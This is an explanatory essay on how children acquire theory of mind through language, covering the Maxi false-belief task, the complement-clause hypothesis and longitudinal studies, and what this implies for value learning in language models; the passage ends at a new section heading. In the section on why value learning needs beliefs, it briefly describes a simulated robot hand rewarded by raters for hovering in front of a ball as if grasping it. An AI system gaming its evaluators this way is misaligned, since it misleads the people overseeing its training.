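# How children learn about minds from language, and what this implies for value learning in language models

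## Background: beliefs, desires, and what value learning requires

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and use them to explain or predict what they do. For example, we use it when we see a neighbour on the doorstep patting their coat pockets and conclude that they want to get in and think their keys are in the coat. Children acquire much of this ability before they start school, and developmental psychologists still disagree about how. Many think language plays a large part. Hearing people talk about what others think and want, or learning the grammar used in such talk, may help children understand that beliefs and desires differ from person to person.

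Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text, so they offer a test of how much understanding of minds can come from language alone. The question also matters in practice, because developers want AI systems to learn what people want, and much of the evidence for that is verbal.

### The chocolate story

Most of this research builds on a 1983 experiment in which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner told children aged three to nine a story about a boy named Maxi. As Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) retell it in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and Maxi goes out to play. While he is away, his mother takes the chocolate, eats a piece, and puts the rest in a green cupboard. The children were asked where Maxi would look for the chocolate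 when he came home.

He will look in the blue cupboard, because he thinks the chocolate is still there. Psychologists call this a false-belief task: a test that asks what someone will do or think when that person's belief differs from the facts. According to the study's abstract, which PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reprints, none of the 3–4-year-olds pointed to the right place in both of the stories they heard. Of the 4–6-year-olds 57% did, and of the 6–9-year-olds 86%. (The "both" is easy to lose in retelling. The 57% is the share of children who got two out of two, so the share of right answers may have been higher.)

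When 4–6-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the chocolate's original place in only about 20% of cases, so forgetting explains little of this. In a sequel to the story, Maxi wants either to trick a rival about where the chocolate is or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had correctly predicted where Maxi would search said 85% of the time that he would send the rival to the green cupboard and the friend to the blue one, even though this would lead the rival to the chocolate and the friend away from it. To answer correctly, a child has to consider both what Maxi is trying to do and what he believes.

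The task gives Maxi a false belief because a true one would not show whether a child is reasoning about beliefs. If Maxi had stayed in the kitchen and watched his mother move the chocolate, he would look in the green cupboard, and a child could predict this just by reporting where the chocolate is, without thinking about Maxi. Researchers use this version, the true-belief condition, as a control. A wrong answer in the false-belief version is harder to interpret. In a near-identical task about a girl named Sally, Bloom and German (2000) note that a child must follow two characters, see that Sally could not have watched the switch, remember two locations, and understand that the question is about where Sally *will* look, not where she should. A three-year-old could have some grasp of belief and still fail at any of these.

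### The language of belief and desire

A mental-state verb, such as *think*, *know*, *want* or *hope*, names a state of mind. A complement clause gives what someone says or thinks. In "Maxi thinks that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard", the complement clause is "that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard".

A sentence can be true even when the complement clause inside it is false, as in the sentence about Maxi. Most other clauses do not work this way. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (de Villiers and de Villiers, 2025) illustrates the difference with two examples. "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if she didn't bake it, but "Miriam relaxed after she baked the bread" can be true only if she did.

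Verbs such as *think* and *know* differ in whether they imply that the clause after them is true. *Think* is non-factive, so "Maxi thinks that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard" leaves open where the chocolate is. *Know* is factive, so "Maxi's mother knows that the chocolate is in the green cupboard" implies that it is there. Reasoning can also be factive or non-factive. A child can work out what someone knows by relying on facts they share, but to work out a false belief, the child has to reason from something the child takes to be untrue.

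*Want* takes a different kind of clause. In "Anna wanted him to play in the garden", the clause "him to play in the garden" cannot be true or false. English speakers therefore don't usually express desires with the grammar that de Villiers and de Villiers single out as suited to false beliefs. Children also come to understand desires earlier than false beliefs. Evidence that complement clauses help children understand beliefs may therefore show little about how they understand desires.

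### Base models and post-training

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A model with only this training is called a base model. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model responds. It can use instructions paired with good answers, people's ratings, or tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics problems. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs and developers train the model to produce more of the kind they judged better.

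This difference matters a lot for the question about language, because a base model is the closest thing we have to a learner that has had only text. When a finished chatbot passes a false-belief task, the ability may have come from the text, the ratings, or both, and we can't tell which from its score alone. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore compared base models with instruction-tuned and reasoning versions.

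### Why value learning needs beliefs

Value learning means having an AI system learn what people want, from evidence such as their words, choices or ratings, so that it can act accordingly. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) suggests that readers can substitute "desire" or "preference" for "value". Preference inference is the step of working out what someone wants from what they say or do. Its best-known technical form is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses a person's behaviour to infer the reward function, a numerical score over outcomes, that the person seems to be trying to maximise.

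In its simple form the method assumes that people act effectively to get what they want, and here beliefs cause trouble. De Font-Reaulx imagines Ben taking a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Perhaps Ben wants anchovies. Perhaps he wants tuna and thinks the can contains tuna. The movement of the hand is the same either way. An action shows what a person wants only to an observer who has some idea what the person believed. (An observer who watched Maxi open the blue cupboard, and who assumed that Maxi knew what was in it, would have to conclude that Maxi was fond of empty cupboards.)

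Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) argued in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that such cases don't average out with more data, because people's mistakes are systematic. If someone keeps missing a preferred option for the same reason, more observations strengthen the impression that they don't want it. In one of the paper's examples, a walker takes a long route to a vegetarian café, apparently to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop. But the walker may instead have set out for a nearby noodle shop, not knowing it was closed. To account for such possibilities, they proposed estimating beliefs and preferences together. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, and criticises earlier methods for assuming that a person's way of choosing stays fixed over time.

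Asking people for ratings does not solve the problem, since ratings also depend on what the raters believe. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an early experiment in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging videos of it. Sometimes raters approved because they thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it. Taking their approval at face value would reward the hand for hovering there. Lang and Forré propose to interpret each rating according to what the rater believed had happened, which would recover the rater's actual preference for grasping. This requires a person or system to know what the rater believed.

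Words have the same gap. A person who asks the way to a pharmacy that shut last year most likely wants medicine.

### Three questions

Discussions of language models and human values often run together three questions that can have different answers:

1. Does language produce an understanding of belief?
2. Does that understanding extend to desires and preferences?
3. Will a system that knows what people want act on it?

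Correctly predicting where Maxi will look answers at most the question about belief. A model could do that reliably and still be poor at telling which can Ben wanted. Knowing what people want also doesn't imply any inclination to help them get it, since a good con artist knows what the victim wants. De Font-Reaulx sets this last problem aside by assuming, for the sake of argument, that the AI's goal is to maximise the human values it has learned. That is a reasonable way to isolate the inference problem, but it assumes the answer to the question about action.

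De Font-Reaulx describes someone who values smoking only because they falsely believe it does negligible harm. Even an AI willing to help this person would have to choose between helping them smoke and acting on what they would want with accurate beliefs. Theory of mind can show that these desires differ, but it cannot determine which one the AI should serve.

### Telling competence from a surface response

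A surface response is an answer driven by the wording or familiar form of a question rather than by the mental state it describes. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) trace much of the disagreement about theory of mind in these models to two different standards. One is whether a model gives the answers people give, and the other is whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They illustrate the difference with a test in which animals show self-recognition by touching a red dot on their own forehead in front of a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects red. The robot would pass the test, but that wouldn't show that it recognises itself.

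If a system only has to answer a fixed list of questions and gets them right, it hardly matters whether it uses a shortcut or has a real grasp of belief. But the two give different answers in some other cases, usually ones nobody thought to test, and a system that has to work out what particular people want will meet such cases all the time. Four signs help to tell the two apart.

A model's answers should still depend on a character's mental state when the wording of a problem changes. In one false-belief task, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a character who cannot see inside forms the wrong belief. If the bag is transparent, the character can see the popcorn and should not be misled, yet models that passed the original task have failed such variants. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes many of these failures to gaps in knowledge of the world, because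 a model that has learned only from text has never seen a transparent bag, and spelling out what transparency implies removes many of the errors. A more thorough test changes the whole setting but keeps the logic. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) built one set of problems about fruit in a nearby box or a distant basket, and a matching set about films starting in 5 or 90 minutes. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made fairly human-like predictions in each set, but its predictions about fruit correlated only 0.48 with its predictions about the equivalent films. The correlation should have been close to 1 if the model had applied a single understanding to both. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the test design is still good.

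Tests of belief understanding should also require success on both true-belief and false-belief cases. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that the simple rule "people look for things where they last saw them" is enough for the Maxi story, though it doesn't mention belief. Children may use another rule, that people who have not seen something will get it wrong. From about age four, just as they begin to pass false-belief tasks, many children start to fail the true-belief version, and they recover only at around eight to ten. The psychologist William Fabricius explains this by the second rule. In most true-belief stories, the character sees the object moved, leaves, and comes back. The character cannot then see into the cupboard, so the child predicts a mistake. The rival explanation is that the question is so trivial that children suspect a trick.

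Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the two explanations on 165 children aged four to seven. In their most informative condition, one story had two characters, one with a true belief and one with a false belief. The contrast made the true-belief question reasonable to ask, but because the character still left, the rule could still give the wrong answer. A child using only the rule should get one of the two answers wrong, but children who had passed a false-belief screening test mostly got both right. Fabricius objected in 2026 that the result depended on the oldest children and that those aged about four and a half were at chance. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, replied that this reanalysis had included children who failed the screening, and that every age group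 among those who passed was at least 75% correct. Their case seems stronger, although they acknowledge that their analysis of this condition was formally exploratory. A language model could likewise score high on false-belief questions just by following a rule, or score low on true-belief questions because they are odd to ask.

For desires, the useful evidence is whether a child or model can infer preferences that nobody has stated. An observer who is told that Ben hates anchovies and has just picked up a can of them should infer that he made a mistake, not that his taste changed. Often the observer must infer a preference without seeing any relevant action. De Font-Reaulx has never had occasion to show that he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but other people can infer this from his more basic concern for health and bodily safety. Scorpions are probably too easy a test for a language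 model, since plenty of text mentions that people dislike them. Desires that depend on one person's circumstances are a better test, because what people generally say is a poor guide to them.

Finally, the inference should change what the system does. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) studied 16 models that process both images and text, and found that the social reasoning they expressed in words did not reliably carry over into coordinated action. Value-learning research often does not test for this. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), for example, presents a method that infers people's goals from when and how they correct a robot. The experiments measure how well the method identifies goals and predicts corrections. Whether a robot with this knowledge would need correcting less often is left for future work.

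## Theories of how language could teach a child about minds

*Meaning as mentalization* recounts that early work on autism held that autistic children had trouble using language socially because they lacked a working theory of mind. Later, some researchers trying to explain why young children fail tasks like the Maxi story proposed the reverse, that children come to understand minds by learning language.

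The theories differ on which part of language matters. It could be a grammatical structure, the words for mental states, ordinary conversation, or something close to teaching.

### A false sentence inside a true one

The psychologist Jill de Villiers points out in *With Language in Mind* (2021) that we rarely mention beliefs while things are going well. In her example, Lizzie is making breakfast, and nobody remarks that she believes the knives are in the drawer. But if she spreads hand cream on her toast, the obvious explanation is "Lizzie thought it was the butter." When de Villiers and colleagues showed children films of similar mix-ups, three-year-olds laughed but offered explanations such as "She likes that." Four- and five-year-olds often said what the person had thought.

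The complement-clause hypothesis, which Jill de Villiers developed with Peter de Villiers, starts from the grammar of the older children's explanation. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. To predict what a mistaken person will do, a child has to represent what that person believes, as something that is false but that the person takes to be true.
2. Pictures and single words can't represent this.
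3. A complement clause after a verb such as *say* or *think* can.
4. Nothing else in a child's experience normally provides a way to do it.
5. So children need to master these clauses before they can reason reliably about false beliefs.

For the premise about pictures, de Villiers and de Villiers borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who considers how someone might draw "there's not a giraffe standing beside me." Drawing a scene without a giraffe is easy, but nobody looking at it would know that the missing giraffe was the point. Single words fail because they don't specify what a person believes. We learn from "Miriam's friend was deluded" that the friend is wrong, but not about what, so we have no idea what the friend will do next. "Miriam's friend thought that Miriam baked the bread" states the belief, which gives us some idea of what the friend will do.

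The Miriam sentences illustrate the premise about complement clauses. If Miriam never baked the bread, she may still have said that she did, but she can't have relaxed after baking it. De Villiers (2000), in *Language and Theory of Mind*, applies the same test to other ways of joining clauses. If there was no pink frog, "The girl laughed and saw a pink frog" and "The girl who saw a pink frog laughed" are both false, but "The girl thought she saw a pink frog" may well be true.

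*Role of Two Types of Syntactic Embedding in Belief Attribution in Adults* describes a close rival to de Villiers's proposal, in which any sentence with one event nested inside another should help children understand minds, including sentences with relative clauses such as "who saw a pink frog". But a false relative clause makes the whole sentence false. If children need examples of true sentences that contain a false part, and not just practice with nesting, relative clauses don't provide them. Words like *if* and *or* do allow a false part inside a true sentence, but they don't attribute the false part to anyone. De Villiers's claim is about the combination of a verb that names what someone says or thinks and a clause that can be false.

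The words inside the clause also have to fit the other person's point of view. Suppose Esmé has been growing mould on some bread for a biochemistry project, and her roommate Lizzie eats the bread without knowing about the project. Esmé can truthfully say "My roommate ate my biochemistry project," but not "My roommate thought she was eating my biochemistry project."

The strength of the whole hypothesis depends on the premise that nothing else will do, which is also the hardest to defend. In 2000 de Villiers argued that children need language to form the concept of a false belief, though they might later think about false beliefs in some other medium. The 2021 paper gives serious weight to the linguist Wolfram Hinzen's more radical idea that grammar itself supplies the concept and people go on relying on it. The two versions make different predictions about an adult who is busy repeating a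 stream of speech aloud. That adult should still be able to predict where Maxi will look if people need language only to acquire the concept, but should struggle if they need it each time they use the concept.

These accounts make the same predictions about children. Children should master complement clauses before they pass false-belief tasks, and this mastery should predict success better than vocabulary or general grammar does. Teaching children these clauses should improve their performance on the tasks even if the lessons never mention thinking.

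### Words, conversation and teaching

A simpler idea is that the verbs matter more than the clauses. Mental states are invisible, so a child who hears a new word like *think* or *forget* has to look for something it could name, and may form the concept by doing so. An example from de Villiers shows how a word can do this. A jigsaw piece in its puzzle and a pen with its cap on both fit tightly, while a frog in a tank and a mop in a bucket both fit loosely. Anyone can tell these things apart, but most English speakers don't notice what the first two share until somebody supplies the words "tight fit" and "loose fit". Korean marks this distinction in its ordinary words for spatial relations, so Korean speakers don't need the prompt. Similarly, the word *think* might lead a child to see what Maxi at the wrong cupboard has in common with Lizzie and the hand cream.

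The vocabulary account predicts that children who hear and understand more mental-state verbs will do better on false-belief tasks, whatever their grammar. One difficulty is that children can use these verbs for a long time without meaning much by them. "I don't know" can be a way of escaping a question, and "I think it's a dog" can mean "maybe it's a dog". Another difficulty is that children use the grammar around a verb to work out its meaning. A verb followed by a clause that may be false may well be about speech or thought, so the vocabulary account may depend partly on the complement account.

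On the conversation account, taking part in everyday talk is enough to show children that people differ in what they know and believe, even without special verbs or clauses. Brandt, in *Social cognitive and later language acquisition*, attributes this view to Paul Harris and colleagues, among others. One person says "rabbit" where another says "bunny", and the woman one child calls "aunt" is another child's mother. People also contradict each other, and the child has to make sense of two incompatible claims about one thing. If this is right, quite simple talk should help, and children cut off from conversation should be late to understand beliefs.

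In *Linguistic Practice and False-belief Tasks*, Van Cleave and Gauker explain attributing beliefs as an extension of making assertions, and attributing desires as an extension of giving commands. On this view, a child has to learn a further use of something people already do with words.

The boldest of these accounts holds that understanding minds is a cultural skill. In *The cultural evolution of mind reading* (2014), Heyes and Frith compare "mind reading", or working out what others think and feel, with reading print. Both recover meaning from signs, depend on dedicated areas of the brain, and vary between cultures around a common core. A dedicated brain area does not show that a skill is inborn. Literate people have one for reading, although writing is only about 5,000 years old, far too recent for evolution to have built a brain area for it. Heyes and Frith accept that infants start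 with mechanisms that give them accurate expectations about behaviour, but argue that explicit mind reading, the kind a child needs to answer a question about Maxi, passes from one generation to the next through verbal instruction. Heyes has since extended the idea to other "cognitive gadgets", including imitation and language, which children build through general-purpose learning from what their society gives them.

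In *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, Strickland and Jacob objected that nobody gives three-year-olds lessons in belief. Heyes replied that teaching can happen without formal lessons. Adults arrange for children to meet easy mental states before hard ones, and in conversation they explain what mental words refer to and how mental states lead to behaviour. Heyes's account therefore predicts that children's progress will depend on what the adults around them say and will differ between cultures. Strickland and Jacob's other objection seems harder to answer. They point out that many societies have had no writing, but they know of none whose healthy adults lack the basic ability to ascribe beliefs, intentions and desires.

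The comparison with print also breaks down because letters are visible and beliefs are not. *How is mindreading really like reading* (2019) suggests basing the analogy on inference instead of decoding. A reader has to work out which of countless possible inferences are relevant, and so does someone trying to understand another person. Culture may mainly provide an apprenticeship in picking out the relevant ones. This looks like a better version of the theory. Children have to learn to notice which facts about Maxi's afternoon matter, such as that he was outside when the chocolate was moved.

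### The case that belief comes first

The traditional view is that children understand beliefs first and then learn how to talk about them. Both this view and the de Villiers hypothesis predict, for opposite reasons, that children who do well with complement clauses will also do well on false-belief tasks. The predictions differ only in the order of the two skills, since on the traditional view children should pass the Maxi story before they master complement clauses.

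Language and the understanding of minds could also influence each other. Children's understanding of what people are trying to do may give them their first hint of what mental-state verbs mean, and learning those verbs may then improve that understanding. Pu, Kiselev and Xiao (2025), in *Language and cognitive function in children*, describe a similar loop between language and self-control, in which words help children follow complicated rules and better self-control leaves them more capacity for difficult grammar. The two-way view is probably the most believable of these theories, but it is also the hardest to test, because it fits almost any pattern of results except one in which all the influence runs in a single direction.

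Nativists go further than the traditional view and hold that we inherit the concept genetically. They rely on studies in which infants far too young to follow a story seem to expect people to act on false beliefs, and look longer when someone doesn't. Several laboratories have failed to replicate such findings. If infants do have the concept, children can't be getting it from grammar. Nativists then have to explain why three-year-olds fail the Maxi task, and Strickland and Jacob give two possible reasons. The child may lack the self-control to keep what she knows about the chocolate out of her answer, or something about the story or question may draw her attention to where the chocolate really is.

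In de Villiers and de Villiers' view, a child must first represent what Maxi believes and then use self-control to hold back the true answer. Self-control can't help a child who can't represent Maxi's belief, because that child has no other answer to give. So a finding that self-control predicts success doesn't by itself favour the nativists. They need to show that children succeed without the language once the task no longer requires self-control.

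The explanation from misunderstanding is a bigger problem for the complement hypothesis. Adults often use *think* as a hedge, so "I think it's in here" means much the same as "It's in here, maybe." A child asked whether Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the blue cupboard might reasonably take this as a question about where the chocolate is. Shevaun Lewis, Valentine Hacquard and Jeffrey Lidz, whose work de Villiers discusses, argue that three-year-olds do have the concept of belief but misunderstand what the adult is asking. If so, children's scores on some tests of complement clauses and some tests of false belief may be correlated simply because the same misunderstanding causes errors on both.

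The psychologists Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed a compromise with two systems, an early one that tracks things like where a person last saw an object, and a later one that represents beliefs in full, including how the person conceives of the object. Language could then matter only for the later system. Frith accepts something like this. Heyes doesn't, and thinks the infants in these experiments are not reading minds at all.

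### Can a child learn the clause without the concept?

Every account that starts from language faces the objection that it is circular. A child would seem to need the idea of a belief before learning that the clause after *thinks* gives the content of one. Fodor made the same point about concepts in general, asking how anyone could learn the word for something with no way of forming the concept.

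The de Villiers reply is that children first learn the clause with verbs of saying. A parent says "You said you ate your peas!" while the peas are still on the plate. The child heard the claim and can see the peas, so she can check both what was said and whether it was true, without guessing about anybody's mind. After enough such cases, she knows that a sentence with *say* can be true even when the clause after the verb is false. When she then hears *think* with the same kind of clause, she can understand it the same way. Learning directly from a sentence like "You thought you fed the dog but you did not!" is much harder, because nobody can check what you thought.

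Some critics suspect that *say* already involves mental states, since people usually say what they believe. De Villiers answers with the example of a mother who is hiding a birthday cake and says she bought paper towels. The clause after *says* is false although the mother has no false belief, and a child can notice the mismatch without working out her motive.

The reply seems to explain how a child could get the format, but not how the child learns to use it. To predict where Maxi will look, the child must associate the sentence "the chocolate is in the blue cupboard" with him and also know that people act on what they think. The psychologist Josef Perner, whose view de Villiers summarises, holds that three-year-olds can already keep a pretend world apart from the real one, but don't yet grasp that a mistaken person takes a false version of the world for the real one and acts accordingly.

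Pretence may supply some of what the verb *say* leaves out. *Let's pretend* argues that children understand complement clauses after verbs of pretending well before they pass standard false-belief tasks, and that pretence is crucial to acquiring theory of mind. When a child pretends that a banana is a phone, she holds it to her ear, so a false proposition shapes what she does. Children can watch others do this or do it themselves.

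Strickland and Jacob apply the objection more widely. They argue that to learn anything from a teacher, a child has to recognise that the teacher means to tell her something, and that this is already mind reading. But recognising an intention is not the same as representing a false belief. De Villiers accepts that infants follow other people's intentions without language and use them to learn their first words, so the circularity is a much bigger problem for the claim that all mind reading is taught than for the complement hypothesis. Heyes doubts that a child needs even to recognise intentions before she can learn from others, because much social learning happens without anyone intending to teach.

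The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber made the most ambitious version of the argument in a comment on their essay. To represent that Leila believes the cat is on the mat, you have to reuse your representation of the cat being on the mat for a new purpose. Sperber had never seen an account of how anyone could learn to do this, and thought teaching it hardly more plausible than teaching a creature without colour vision to see colours. Yet complement clauses involve a very similar kind of reuse, since the words "the cat is on the mat" keep their form and take on a new role after *believes*. The de Villiers hypothesis is therefore at least a candidate for the missing account. Sperber would presumably reply that understanding the clause already requires the ability. The main question is whether a learner can pick up a grammatical pattern first and come to understand what it expresses by using it.

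### What the accounts predict for a learner with only text

Applying the theories above to a language model takes some extrapolation, because they concern children, who know a lot about people before they know any grammar. A base model has had no conversation or perception, and it has no wants of its own. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues note that language models also need several orders of magnitude more language than children do before they begin to succeed at theory-of-mind tasks.

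The complement hypothesis looks the most encouraging for language models. Text is full of complement clauses, including many that the narrator goes on to contradict. The hypothesis suggests that a model should be able to learn to represent false beliefs, and that a model trained on text without these clauses should do worse on belief than on other things. One difficulty is that a model can only check one sentence against another, whereas a child can check what someone said against the world. A sentence such as "He said he had eaten his peas, but they were still on his plate" may be good enough, since the learner has to know the facts for the argument to work but doesn't obviously have to see them.

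The vocabulary account's predictions for language models depend on how a word helps the learner. If hearing *think* helps because it prompts a child to look for the state it names, a model, which has nowhere to look, should use the word fluently but do badly when a story implies a belief without mentioning it. If a word's meaning can be recovered from the other words around it, the model should do well on such stories. On the conversation account, base models should do well if exposure to clashing perspectives is enough, because novels and online arguments contain more of them than any child will ever hear. If the learner has to take part, base models should be weak, because nobody contradicts them or asks what they meant while they are learning, and training on dialogue should help.

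The cultural account gives text a larger role, because literate cultures write down so much of their psychology. Little Red Riding Hood doesn't know that the wolf has eaten her grandmother, and the plot makes no sense to a reader who misses this. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that fairy tales, novels and film scripts amount to large training sets for theory of mind. Strickland and Jacob, however, use the same story to argue that children couldn't learn mind reading from it, because they need mind reading to follow it. If the cultural account is right, a model should learn the explicit psychology of the cultures that wrote its training text, and have gaps wherever people find something too obvious to write down. It would also lack an infant's starting mechanisms and an adult to make sure that the easy cases come first.

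On Sperber's view, a model with no built-in capacity to represent beliefs should never acquire one. Its correct answers should depend on surface features of the text, so it should fail when the wording or setting changes. A model that kept track of beliefs through such changes would be strong evidence that the capacity can be learned. It would not show that children learn it the same way, since they learn from far less language and may start with some built-in ability. A model's failure would be even less informative, because many of the accounts could explain it.

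Simulation theory, another theory of how adults understand each other, holds that we work out what other people think and feel by imagining ourselves in their place and consulting our own reactions. Van Duijn and colleagues find it hard to see how this would work without a body or a mental life, though they add that models often write as a character, which is at least a parallel. On this theory, a model that can't simulate might still follow beliefs fairly well, since a story usually reports who saw what. It should have more trouble working out what a person would want in a situation nobody has written about, which people can do by asking themselves what they would want.

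## Studies that follow children's language and their understanding of belief

Children who do well on language tests tend to do well on false-belief tasks. In 2007 Karen Milligan, Janet Astington and Lisa Ain Dack pooled 104 studies of almost 9,000 children and found a moderate to large correlation, which remained when they controlled for age. Early language scores also predicted later false-belief scores better than early false-belief scores predicted later language scores.

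The theories disagree about which part of language matters, and on this the pooled results seem to favour complement clauses. As de Villiers and de Villiers summarise them, tests of the words children understand accounted for 12% of the variation in false-belief scores, tests of meaning for 23%, general language tests for 27% and grammar tests for 29%. A test called memory for complements accounted for 44%, though fewer studies had used it. (As correlations, these figures run from about 0.35 for vocabulary to about 0.66 for complements.)

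In a typical item from the complement test, the child hears that a woman said a girl had a bug in her hair, but that it was only a leaf. The child then has to report what the woman said. On items like this, three-year-olds tend to answer with what was really there, a leaf, even though they have just heard that the woman said it was a bug.

Some of that 44% probably arises because the two kinds of test are so alike. Boeg Thomsen, Theakston and colleagues (2021), in *Do complement clauses really support false-belief reasoning?*, point out that one influential study used the question "What did she think she bought?" to test complement clauses and "What did you think was in the box?" to test false belief. A child who can't follow one of these questions probably can't follow the other, whatever she understands about beliefs. In the complement test, the child also sees a close-up of the leaf and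 no picture of a bug, so she has to hold back an obvious answer, much as she does with Maxi's chocolate.

In 2017 Farrar and colleagues reviewed 18 studies that had measured both complement clauses and general language. In ten of them, general language explained false-belief scores better than complement clauses did. But six of those ten tested children learning Cantonese or Korean, so which measure explains the scores better may depend on the language.

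### Which comes first

To decide between the complement hypothesis and the traditional view that belief comes first, researchers have to test the same children repeatedly.

In a study published in 2002, Jill de Villiers and Jennie Pyers tested the language and false-belief understanding of 28 preschoolers four times over a year. The children mastered complement clauses before they began to pass false-belief tasks consistently. De Villiers and Pyers had expected children to need an understanding of false belief before they could handle these clauses. Mastery of the clauses tracked false-belief scores better than the general variety and complexity of the children's sentences did. *Linguistic Markers of Theory of Mind in Spontaneous Speech*, a 2025 review, describes another study with three rounds of testing, in which early grammar predicted later theory of mind but early theory of mind did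 not predict later language.

Suppose two children have the same false-belief score in September, and the one with better grammar scores higher on false belief by spring. That is hard to explain if belief understanding drives grammar and not the other way round. But it doesn't show that grammar caused the improvement, because something else, such as general mental maturity, may have raised both scores and shown up earlier in the grammar test. The September score is also only a rough measure of what a child understood, since it rests on a handful of questions and she may have guessed right or been distracted. Controlling for that score therefore misses some of her real early understanding, which a good language test may pick up.

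Like language, executive function seems to come before false-belief understanding. Executive function is the set of skills, including self-control and working memory, that people use to manage their own thinking. Devine and Hughes (2014), in *Relations between false belief understanding and executive function in early childhood*, pooled 102 studies of nearly 10,000 children and found that early executive function predicted later false-belief understanding, but not the reverse. Perhaps language and executive function both contribute, but we would also see roughly this pattern if false-belief tasks were just slow to register a more general improvement.

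Boeg Thomsen and colleagues designed their study to deal with several of these problems. They tested 45 English children at around age three and again six months later. They kept complement clauses out of the false-belief questions. Their complement test used eight different verbs instead of the usual one or two, and showed no pictures of the wrong answer. In one item, Nick finds a rope but shouts that he found a snake, and the child has to say what Nick shouted. They also measured vocabulary, grammar, memory, self-control and the ability to switch between rules.

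Children who were better with complement clauses were more likely to answer the false-belief questions correctly six months later, even after controlling for their earlier false-belief scores. None of the memory or executive-function measures improved the prediction. But early false-belief scores also predicted later skill with complement clauses, so Boeg Thomsen and colleagues concluded that each ability influences the other.

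This is a better test than the earlier ones, but its evidence is weak. Even at the second session, the children averaged only 2.6 correct answers out of five, no better than chance. The researchers' simulations gave the study only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting effects of the size it found. They also started with about twenty possible predictors and dropped the weakest one at a time, which tends to make the remaining predictors look stronger than they are. One of the remaining results is that children who better understood the difference between *might* and *must* later did worse with complement clauses. It is hard to think of a reason for this, and with so few children it may well be noise.

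### A larger study of preschoolers

De Villiers and de Villiers tried to fix the problem of small samples by studying 258 children at subsidised preschools in Texas and Florida. About 90% of the children came from low-income families. The researchers first tested them in September, when they were between 3.3 and 5.3 years old, and repeated the tests in April or May.

Each round had 14 false-belief questions. Eight came from verbal tasks, including stories like Maxi's, and six used pictures and very few words. In one of the picture questions, a boy is fishing and his rod is bending. The child lifts a flap and sees that the boy has hooked a boot. To answer correctly, the child must then choose a picture of a fish for the boy's thought bubble.

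The researchers measured vocabulary by having children name pictures. They chose a grammar test that does not penalise speakers of African American English, since more than half the children were African American. The complement test had eight items, all with the verb *say*. To test inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a tempting response, the researchers had children follow a nice bird's instructions and ignore a naughty dragon's. A second game, in which children had to knock when the tester tapped and tap when the tester knocked, was meant to measure the same ability. But scores on the two games barely correlated (about 0.13 in September), so the main analysis measured inhibitory control with the bird and dragon game alone.

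Average false-belief scores rose over the year from 5.9 to 9.0 out of 14, though the paper's discussion gives 5.5 and 10.5 without explaining the difference. To find out what explained the scores, de Villiers and de Villiers fitted a structural equation model, which estimates many relationships together. This lets researchers test how closely one ability is related to another when the rest are held constant, and whether an early skill matters directly or through a later one. The coefficients are in standard deviations, so a coefficient of 0.355 means that children one standard deviation better at complement clauses scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on false belief, other things being equal.

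| Ability | September ability and September false belief | September ability and spring false belief, direct | Spring ability and spring false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complement clauses | 0.355 | none | 0.269 |
| Vocabulary | 0.163 | 0.179 | none |
| Grammar | 0.158 | none | none |
| Inhibitory control | 0.12 | 0.111 | none |

In September, all four abilities were associated with the children's false-belief scores. By spring, the only current ability still associated with the scores was the children's grasp of complement clauses, though their early vocabulary and inhibitory control still had some influence. De Villiers and de Villiers suggest that vocabulary, grammar and self-control help a child get any false-belief questions right, and that complement clauses matter most after that. This could explain why smaller studies disagree, since each may have tested children at a slightly different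 stage.

The study is evidence against the idea that complement clauses merely stand in for general language ability, because skill with them is linked to false-belief scores at both ages even after controlling for vocabulary and grammar. It is weaker evidence about causes. September skill with complement clauses had no direct effect on spring false-belief scores. Its effect was indirect, through spring skill with the same clauses, with coefficients of 0.475 for the first step and 0.269 for the second, which multiply to about 0.13. The direct coefficient for early vocabulary, 0.179, is larger. In a simpler regression that predicted spring false-belief scores from September measures, vocabulary also had the larger coefficient, 0.261 against 0.138 for complement clauses.

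So de Villiers and de Villiers base the special role they give to complement clauses mostly on tests from the same time of year, where the order of events can't show which ability helped the other. They also report no path from September false-belief scores to spring complement scores, the direction in which Boeg Thomsen and colleagues found an effect. The results might look much the same if some children came to understand beliefs better over the winter and this helped them with the complement test.

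The fading effect of inhibitory control probably doesn't mean much, because by spring most children got full marks on the bird-and-dragon game. Spring complement scores were also high, averaging 7.3 out of 8, so the result for complements depends heavily on the minority who were still making mistakes. The model fitted best when complement skill influenced inhibitory control (0.329) and not the reverse, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that the complement test only measures self-control.

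### What parents say about thinking and knowing

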